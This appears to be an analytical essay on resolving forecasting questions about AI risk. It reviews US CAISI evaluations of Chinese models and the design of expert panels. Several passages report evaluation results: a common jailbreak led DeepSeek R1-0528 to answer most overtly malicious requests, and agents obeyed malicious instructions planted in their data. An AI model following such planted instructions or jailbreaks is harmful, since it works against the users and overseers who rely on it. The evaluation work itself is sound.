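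Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. The testing continued, but Lutnick's statement tied it much more closely to American commercial interests.

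The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from the People's Republic of China (PRC) and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American systems, but NIST mentions no instruction to publish those assessments.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

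CAISI's first report under that instruction compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them private. It ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's online service, according to Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

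NIST reports that the best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety rules), DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data (hijacking). The summary doesn't give the underlying hijacking rates, so this could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%.

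The report also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

The choice of American model affects how large the gap looks. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for these models alongside those of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the developer Moonshot AI. The table shows a selection, in percent:

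| Benchmark | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

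DeepSeek V3.1 scored below the better of the two leading American models on all six tests, and trailed by at least 30 percentage points in cyber. But it beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison with open weights, on every test in the table outside cyber. The comparison with gpt-oss would have been more useful than the headline to a reader choosing a model to download.

Lutnick's comment in the press release was much stronger than the findings. He said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", while according to the text below, DeepSeek's weaknesses "may" pose a risk. MeriTalk reported that CAISI called the results preliminary and endorsed no model. A forecasting question that accepted any statement in the press release could therefore have resolved on Lutnick's opinion.

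### Four later evaluations

CAISI's reports became more restrained. Its December 2025 evaluation called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable PRC model at its release but said it still lagged behind leading American models. Kimi did lag in cyber and software, but it had the highest score of the seven models on one mathematics test. It was heavily censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

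In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It also reported that on five of seven benchmarks V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. The 2025 report had reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's costs. The inclusion of the newer comparison is some evidence that CAISI was not trying only to flatter American companies.

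CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched the American model GPT-5.2 overall, about six months after GPT-5.2's release. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released about four months before GLM-5.2. No public hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it was less robust than American closed models to attacks that CAISI's automated system developed.

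Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, "significantly below" the best American models. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, but never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

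The two July documents are not fully consistent. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench is 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second. Different settings or chance could explain such a small gap, but a question with a 22% threshold would have resolved differently depending on the document used. The first document also says that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, while the second makes the same claim without "probably".

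The evaluations' dates are uncertain too. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it was either published or revised after that date. NIST's web pages on the other evaluations show later update dates but don't list what changed. A resolver working to a deadline should save a copy.

### Objections to the 2025 report

Hartford called the 2025 report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes uncensored AI models, so he has an interest in the dispute, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

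Hartford mainly complains that the report blurred two ways of using DeepSeek. The company's app sends data to China, while weights running on a user's own computer send nothing. He stresses that the report found no backdoor or spying in the weights. Just Security agrees that running a Chinese model on American hardware keeps the data at home, but replies that the model still repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. Both are right, because they discuss different dangers. CAISI's jailbreak and censorship results apply to downloaded weights, but none shows that a downloaded model spies on its user.

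Hartford also asked why CAISI had tested no other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral. CAISI did test one, gpt-oss, but Hartford calls it very easy to jailbreak, and it is unclear from NIST's summary whether the 8% rate for American models includes it. Without results for more open models, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's being Chinese rather than open.

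His third objection is that outsiders can't check private benchmarks. The later DeepSeek evaluation shows why CAISI uses them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which was fixed in advance, it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their scores. Private tests prevent this but leave outsiders dependent on the institute. V4 Pro was also weak on a largely private reasoning test owned by an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, so the gap doesn't come only from CAISI's own benchmarks.

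CAISI also took some care to be fair. It checked its set-up for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by reproducing some of the developers' own scores. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and reported that scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

### Which models CAISI reports on

All five evaluations described above are of Chinese models, and American models appear in them only for comparison. CAISI's last full reports on an American model appear to be those on the joint tests of late 2024, before CAISI took its current name.

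This pattern is evidence of a national purpose, though it doesn't show that any result is wrong. The Action Plan requires CAISI to publish on PRC models, and open weights let it do so without permission. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers to test unreleased American models. An unbiased institute might publish a similar list under the same rules.

A forecaster should treat the absence of a published CAISI finding of uplift differently for an American model than for a Chinese one. Suppose CAISI would detect real uplift in either model 80% of the time, and would then publish the finding 90% of the time for the Chinese model and 30% for the American one. If uplift is real, the chance of a published finding is 72% for the Chinese model and 24% for the American. If the forecaster starts at 50% for each and CAISI publishes nothing, the estimate should fall to about 22% for the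 Chinese model but only to 43% for the American.

### Whether American models get the same treatment

CAISI runs the same capability tests on American and Chinese models. For the 2026 cyber comparisons, it switched off the filters that American developers add around their models, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. CAISI disclosed this, but the tests therefore compare Chinese models that anyone can download with American models in a form the public can't use, so the gap in what ordinary users can do is smaller than the charts show.

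For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched those filters back on for the American models and ran the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run on a user's own computer. This setup is realistic, but it compares American products, filters included, with Chinese models alone, so it doesn't show which developers trained their models to refuse more reliably.

The censorship test is less even-handed. CAISI also gave it to American models, but it measures only whether a model repeats Chinese government narratives. The reports described here include no equivalent test for American government narratives. Chinese models unsurprisingly do worse, and the result doesn't show whether American models repeat their own government's narratives.

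CAISI also wrote about hijacking in a different tone for American and Chinese models, though tone is hard to measure. Before it tested DeepSeek, it published hijacking tests on an American model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In that post, CAISI presented the model as more robust against known attacks and used it to illustrate a technical lesson, that evaluators should design new attacks for each new system. In the DeepSeek press release, it described hijacking as a possible risk to national security. Some of the difference is fair, since DeepSeek did much worse than its American rivals in the same test. But I think the difference also reflects CAISI's mandate, which gives it a reason to describe weaknesses in foreign models as threats. Axios quoted a Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, who hoped the DeepSeek report would help pass a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

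The 2026 reports are plainer. They have neutral titles, no ministerial quotations in their text and several findings in the Chinese models' favour.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Other bodies have estimated the same lag, which gives an outside check on CAISI:

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subject areas | About 6 months |
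| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models in general | 4 months |

Epoch AI's figure covers open models from any country, CAISI's figures compare Chinese with American models, and UK AISI's figure covers only cyber. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives no lag in months, so the two figures for that model are based on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched.

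The table gives no sign that CAISI consistently exaggerates the American lead. Its general estimate in May was twice as long as Epoch AI's, but its cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 is at the bottom of UK AISI's range.

It is also unclear whether bias would lengthen or shorten the estimated lag. Lutnick described Chinese AI as both inferior and dangerous. A long lag supports the claim that it is inferior, while a short one makes it look more threatening and could help the case for more funding or tighter export controls.

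CAISI's method shows why the choice of tests matters so much. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, each with an estimated ability or difficulty. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the table of results, scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

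If 460 points correspond to eight months, one month equals about 58 points. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, or about half a month. Random error in that score is therefore far too small to explain the four-month gap between CAISI and Epoch AI.

The choice and weighting of tests could account for much more. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and one of them, abstract reasoning, contained only the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark. That benchmark therefore counted as much as the three mathematics tests in V4 Pro's results table combined. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, against 63% for Opus 4.6, but did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. By July CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from its overall measure. Some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six may come from that change, so a question about whether the lag is shrinking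 should specify the same set of tests at both dates.

The joint Kimi K3 assessment is also weaker confirmation than two separate reports would have been, because UK AISI and CAISI signed the same text and used the same results. It shows that a British institute was willing to support an unfavourable finding about a Chinese model, but Britain is an American ally and not a neutral judge.

### Tests from the Chinese side

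The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese institute with government backing, also published risk tests of both Chinese and American models in July 2025. It reported that none had crossed its "red lines", the thresholds for intolerable risk. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of the models had reached its lower threshold, which serves as a warning.

The laboratory applied the same thresholds to both countries' models and didn't single out American ones as dangerous in this finding. One report can't establish how Chinese state-linked bodies usually behave. The report's wording also raises the same problem as Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautionary ratings, because a resolver can't tell from "could not rule out" whether the laboratory thought uplift was likely.

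### What the evaluations show about uplift

None of CAISI's evaluations compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet, so none of them measures uplift. Some are still relevant to it:

| Finding | What it measures | Bearing on uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than American models | Willingness to answer | Indirect; CAISI didn't grade accuracy |
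| Kimi K3 completes a simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts | The model's ability on its own | Indirect; no human attacker took part |
| DeepSeek agents obey planted instructions | Danger to the model's own user | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking repeats party talking points in Chinese | Censorship | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro costs less on most tests | Price | Slight; repeated attempts are cheaper |
| DeepSeek downloads rise by nearly 1,000% | Adoption | None per person, though more people have access |

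CAISI's biology test scored how often a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, "not accuracy". A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous on this test, even though it could leave a novice worse off than a search engine would.

A model's lag in months is a poor substitute for measuring what novices can do with it, because a less capable model can provide more uplift if its safeguards are weaker. The novice in the earlier illustration had a 3% chance of a successful attack with Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests, so suppose the novice always gets past them and still has a 50% chance of gaining access to the network. If the model then succeeds 10% of the time, the novice's chance is 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If only half of novices could get such a large model running, the chance would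 be 2.5%, slightly lower than with Claude Mythos Preview.

Manifold's CBRN market lists CAISI, under its old name, as one of its authorities, but nothing in these reports satisfies the market's clause. CAISI states that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions, but not that barriers have fallen for non-experts, so even a generous resolver should answer NO.

I would still resolve a cyberattack version of the clause NO, though it would be a closer call. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. A generous resolver might infer that such a person needs less skill than before, but the institutes didn't say so, and getting into the network may be the hardest part for a novice.

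### Other US bodies a question might name

Other parts of the US government besides CAISI also work on these risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce called TRAINS, which brought together experts from departments including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to test AI for national security risks. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. If a question named "the US government" as its authority, a statement from any of these agencies might count.

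In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a report on AI and CBRN threats, as required by an executive order from President Biden that President Trump later revoked. The report warned that, as AI advanced, lower barriers to entry might help malicious actors at every skill level plan and carry out CBRN attacks. This warning is close to the subject of the Manifold clause and covers all four kinds of weapon, but it describes a possible future and gives no baseline. The department is also not on the market's list. A one-off report is a poor authority for a question with a later deadline because nobody is required to update it.

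In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, who has no background in the technology industry according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), said that "the risk of not being first is high". Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Trump named leaders from intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, but none from NIST.

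If the force's report discusses weapons or cyberattacks, a resolver might want to use it, but the force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead, and its leaders answer to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton also runs ODNI, so matching statements from ODNI and the force would not be independent.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). CAISI could therefore write in a future report that "SI" has materially lowered barriers for non-experts. A sensible resolver would accept that as a statement about AI, but a question writer can avoid any dispute by specifying in advance that official synonyms for AI count.

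## Expert panels convened to decide a question

A question writer who trusts no existing authority can have a panel of experts vote on the question. But the panel can be wrong. Whoever picks the members, words the question and sets the number of votes needed also has a large influence on the answer.

### A council in place of a source

Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) is a long list of questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. Many would be resolved by the best judgement of a "resolution council", where most writers would name a source. One question is what the council will estimate as the computing power used in the largest training run by a given date. Another is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models. China will probably not publish that figure, so the council would have to guess in good faith.

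When a council resolves a question about Chinese spending, forecasters have to predict what its members will believe, which may differ from what China spent. This is reasonable if the council will have good evidence by the deadline, but Sempere recognizes that it works poorly otherwise. He notes that a council could rule on how much extinction risk comes from training runs of a given size, but would not necessarily know more about it than the forecasters. On AI uplift, a council could judge a finished laboratory trial, but it would have no baseline for a real attack.

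The council also has to do the work of resolving the questions, and Sempere warns that some of his might need a small research project. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), he describes forecasting platforms that pay little or nothing, so people forecast as a hobby and drop out as their careers advance. An unpaid council would probably lose members for the same reason. Metaculus later developed some of the list's questions for its own forecasters.

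### The AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute already asks a question that depends on a panel's vote. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they would expect this to happen, if it does.

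The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will ever agree, and 2050 as the year if it does. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with 2047 as the year. Taking the experts' year as having a 50% chance of being met if a majority ever agrees, the rough chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore overstate their forecast.

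The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Nobody is likely to test a system in every occupation, so a vote is a practical way to decide whether one qualifies. But a footnote to the same article defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that beat most lawyers but not the best ones could meet the first definition and fail the second, while one that beat everybody at ten times the cost of human labour would meet only the second. If panelists had different definitions in mind, they would be voting on different questions.

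The panelists are also predicting their own verdict, so one who has forecast AGI for 2050 may be more willing to judge that year's systems to be AGI, even without money at stake. A vote in 2050 would need rules on who counts as a panelist, since many of today's members will have left and someone will have chosen their replacements.

Readers can easily misunderstand forecasts of a vote, as an earlier question to the same panel shows. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out that the answers are predicted shares of the panel, not probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it.

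The options can also bias the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Respondents who expected less could still choose it as the "best match", but a reader of the results could not tell them apart from respondents who expected exactly that scenario.

### Members, evidence and the ballot

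The choice of panel members can determine the result of a vote. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. A panel of superforecasters drawn from these 22 people would have been sceptical, and a panel of domain experts would mostly have been concerned.

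Even experts from a single pool differ a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A question writer can limit the effect of a biased choice of panelists by publishing a long list of candidates when the question opens and drawing the panel from it at random later. Drawing late also makes members harder to lobby. One earlier council of volunteer AI researchers planned to pick the voters for each verdict at random.

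Panel members can all receive the same file or search for evidence themselves. A shared file lets outsiders check what the verdict was based on, but whoever compiles it can leave things out. Members who search for themselves may find more, but they may also vote on different evidence.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI, which helped limit bias. After the trial, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, but they did so before learning which group each sample came from, so they could not deliberately favour either group. A panel could likewise fix its standard of proof before any results exist and read studies with the names of the developers and authors removed.

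The evidence may also involve conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the Manifold market names as an authority, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but a panel should still know about such links, perhaps through a separate note on funding if the studies are anonymous.

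Open votes let the public see who decided and why, but a junior member may follow a senior one, and a researcher may hesitate to annoy a company that funds the field. The Delphi method is a compromise in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says this reduces the influence of status and conformity and removes disagreements that come only from misread definitions. For a forecasting question, the panel could then publish the vote count and the reasons without names.

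A panel can have as few as two members, like the pair of judges who settled a $100,000 debate on COVID-19's origin against the company Rootclaim. Panel members should earn the same fee whichever answer they give. They should not forecast or trade on the question, because a member with money on YES could help make that the panel's answer.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose nine members vote on whether AI has given novices uplift. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five members are. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

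C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from nine. Adding the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives

0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1556 + 0.0404 ≈ 0.90

The majority is right about 90% of the time, although each member is right only 70% of the time. The majority would be right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 84% on a panel of five.

A simple majority is not the only possible threshold. The table uses the same nine members and a forecaster who starts by giving uplift a 50% chance of being real:

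| Votes needed for YES | Chance of YES if uplift is real (s) | Chance of YES if it is not (f) | Forecaster's estimate after YES | Estimate after NO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 3% | 97% | 22% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% | 99% | 35% |

A higher threshold makes a YES more convincing and a NO less so. If a YES requires seven votes, the panel will miss real uplift more than half the time.

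If the rule requires five votes out of nine and two members don't vote, the panel's chance of recognising real uplift falls from 90% to 65%. If the rule requires only a majority of those voting, the chance falls to 87%, but without a quorum (a minimum number of voters), three people could decide a question meant for nine. A reserve list avoids both problems by providing replacements for absent members.

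A single member's conflict of interest can change the panel's decision. Under the five-vote rule, one member decides the outcome whenever the other eight split four to four. This happens about 14% of the time if each member is right 70% of the time, and about 27% of the time if the case is so balanced that each is equally likely to vote either way.

With these choices made, a panel question on uplift might read:

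> A panel of nine experts will decide this question in January 2029. The platform will draw them at random from a list of 30 published when the question opens, and will draw a replacement for anyone who cannot vote. Members will vote in secret on this statement: "A controlled study published by 31 December 2028 shows that AI at least doubled the share of novices who completed its main laboratory task, compared with internet access alone." A novice is a person with no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. The question resolves YES if at least six members vote for the statement. Members will receive a fixed fee and may not forecast or trade on the question.

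The trial by Hong and colleagues would not support a YES, because a smaller share of the AI group completed the core sequence. A later trial might find completion rates of 12% with AI and 5% without, but have too few participants to rule out chance. The members would then have to decide whether it "shows" a doubling, which an administrator with 15 minutes could not do well.

### Why nine experts may not be nine opinions

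The 90% figure assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Experts on AI and biology read the same papers, trained in similar departments and often know each other, so one misleading study can lead most of them to the same wrong answer.

Suppose the published evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and each member then has an 80% chance of voting correctly. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each member has only a 30% chance. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. But a majority of nine is right 98% of the time when the evidence is good and 10% of the time when it is misleading. Overall that is

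0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.80

The panel's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, and recruiting more members barely helps. When the evidence they all read is misleading, most members of even a thousand-person panel would nearly always choose the wrong answer, so the panel could not do better than about 80%. Adding someone who works from different evidence would help more than adding another reader of the same papers.

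Agreement among reviewers can be weaker evidence for a forecast when they all use the forecaster's model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively. Those are close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers were filling in the parameters of his model, so a flaw in its structure would have affected everyone's answer. Sharing a model does not guarantee agreement, however. Righetti also cites cases where experts using similar models reached very different conclusions, including on nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

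### How well experts have predicted

The assumption that each member is right 70% of the time is generous for some questions in this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, and 78% had a doctorate. Respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how 13 possible AI capabilities would change that risk.

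The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, so the typical forecast was off by about five years or more. AI had probably also gained another of the capabilities, giving strong answers to long written questions on biological threats. Both experts and superforecasters misjudged when AI would match the best team of virologists, so a majority of either group would probably have voted wrongly on whether it would happen before 2030.

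On the laboratory trial, the errors went the other way. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted how many novices would complete the core sequence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | With AI | Gap in percentage points |
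| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. For novices with AI, the superforecasters' median was about 11 percentage points too high and the virologists' was about 35 points too high. The virologists may have forgotten how hard these techniques are for a beginner.

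The superforecasters' advantage is much smaller on uplift itself. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 8 points, and the virologists' medians imply 10, whereas the trial found a small loss. In proportional terms the virologists came closer, because they expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The gap between two medians is only a rough guide to the gap a typical forecaster expected. The superforecasters were mainly better at judging how often novices fail, so a panel of them would have had a much larger advantage on a question about success rates than on one about the difference AI makes.

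The groups were also small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between them was statistically significant. However, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the repeated samples the researchers drew from the data. This is moderate evidence, from one trial, that superforecasters predict such trials better.

Across the two studies, participants expected a model to do well on a written test later than it did, and they overestimated how much models would help a person in a laboratory. The studies therefore don't show that experts are generally too worried or too relaxed about AI. A panel that relied on its members' expectations instead of results might resolve a question about capability too late and one about uplift too early.

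### Predicting a trial and reading one

Unlike the people in these studies, a panel that resolves a question reads results that already exist. Neither study scored anyone on that task. A virologist who guessed badly how many novices would succeed may still be the best person to judge whether the trial's tasks resemble the work of making a dangerous virus.

Parry and colleagues provide a hint of how experts respond to results. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the outcome of the trial, which was disappointing for AI, and gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The participants had also seen each other's forecasts, and three months of other news had passed, so the trial was not the only influence.

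Their estimates also became closer together, perhaps because good evidence had settled some disagreements or because people had moved towards the group. A resolver would welcome agreement based on evidence, but people following the group is a concern because it leaves less independent judgement for a vote to combine.

Panel members who looked beyond the trial's main result would have reason to disagree about whether it showed uplift. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. A member who counted only finished work would vote NO on uplift, while one who also counted progress towards it might vote YES.

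A superforecaster may be good at noticing that these extra comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one, because researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance. A laboratory scientist may be better at judging what the trial left out, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory. A mixed panel would have both skills, but its vote would still go wrong if the question did not say which outcome counts.

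Panels can also be part of the measurement. One of Righetti's two thresholds for dangerous AI is a trial result, but the other requires a panel of experts to rate AI-assisted attack plans as "satisfactory". A question that used his thresholds to avoid a vote on uplift would therefore still depend on the panel's judgment of the plans.

### The same subject, different questions

Question writers could also rely on existing expert reports. Two come from RAND. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan biological attacks in a red-team study published in January 2024. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reports on conversations with three models. The US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the watchdog for the treaty banning chemical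 weapons, set up a temporary group under its Scientific Advisory Board. The group's findings are in *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026). Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025.

| Work | What it examined | Who judged | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plans by teams with and without an AI model | Experts who scored the plans | No significant difference |
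| Brent and McKelvey | Models' guidance on recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | The two authors | Models can already guide motivated users |
| National Academies, 2025 | Mainly AI tools for biology | A committee of scientists | Tools can help design toxins, but not a new virus from scratch |
| OPCW | AI's effects on the chemical weapons treaty | A temporary expert group | Misuse could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals |
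| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophic harm from AI in weapons and cyberattacks | Experts in that risk | 21% over five years without new safeguards |

The two RAND publications tested different things, so their conclusions could both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. The 2024 study measured uplift in planning by comparing teams that had a model with teams that had only the internet. Brent and McKelvey checked whether models gave accurate instructions and used no comparison group. A model can give accurate instructions that a determined person could also have found online. Brent and McKelvey also used different models, which were versions from 2024.

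Brent and McKelvey also doubt that tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing, is much of a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The later trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against the strongest form of their view, because most participants failed even with models that had no safety filters. But they were novices with eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and a more committed person might do better. If a question named only "RAND" as its authority, a resolver could cite one RAND publication for NO and another for YES.

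The National Academies' conclusion is more reassuring than Brent and McKelvey's mostly because it concerns designing a new virus, which is much harder than recovering a known one. It also concerns tools for biologists, not chatbots for novices. The committee could be right that no tool can design a new virus even if chatbots were helping novices with existing ones, so its finding should not resolve a question about novices in either direction.

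Like the United Nations panel on AI, the OPCW group has its own mandate. The organisation's Director-General asked it to consider how AI affects the treaty and how the organisation could use AI itself, so much of its advice concerns processing declarations and training inspectors. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings. This mix of sponsors makes the report harder to dismiss as one country's view, though it may also push the group towards wording that all the sponsors can accept.

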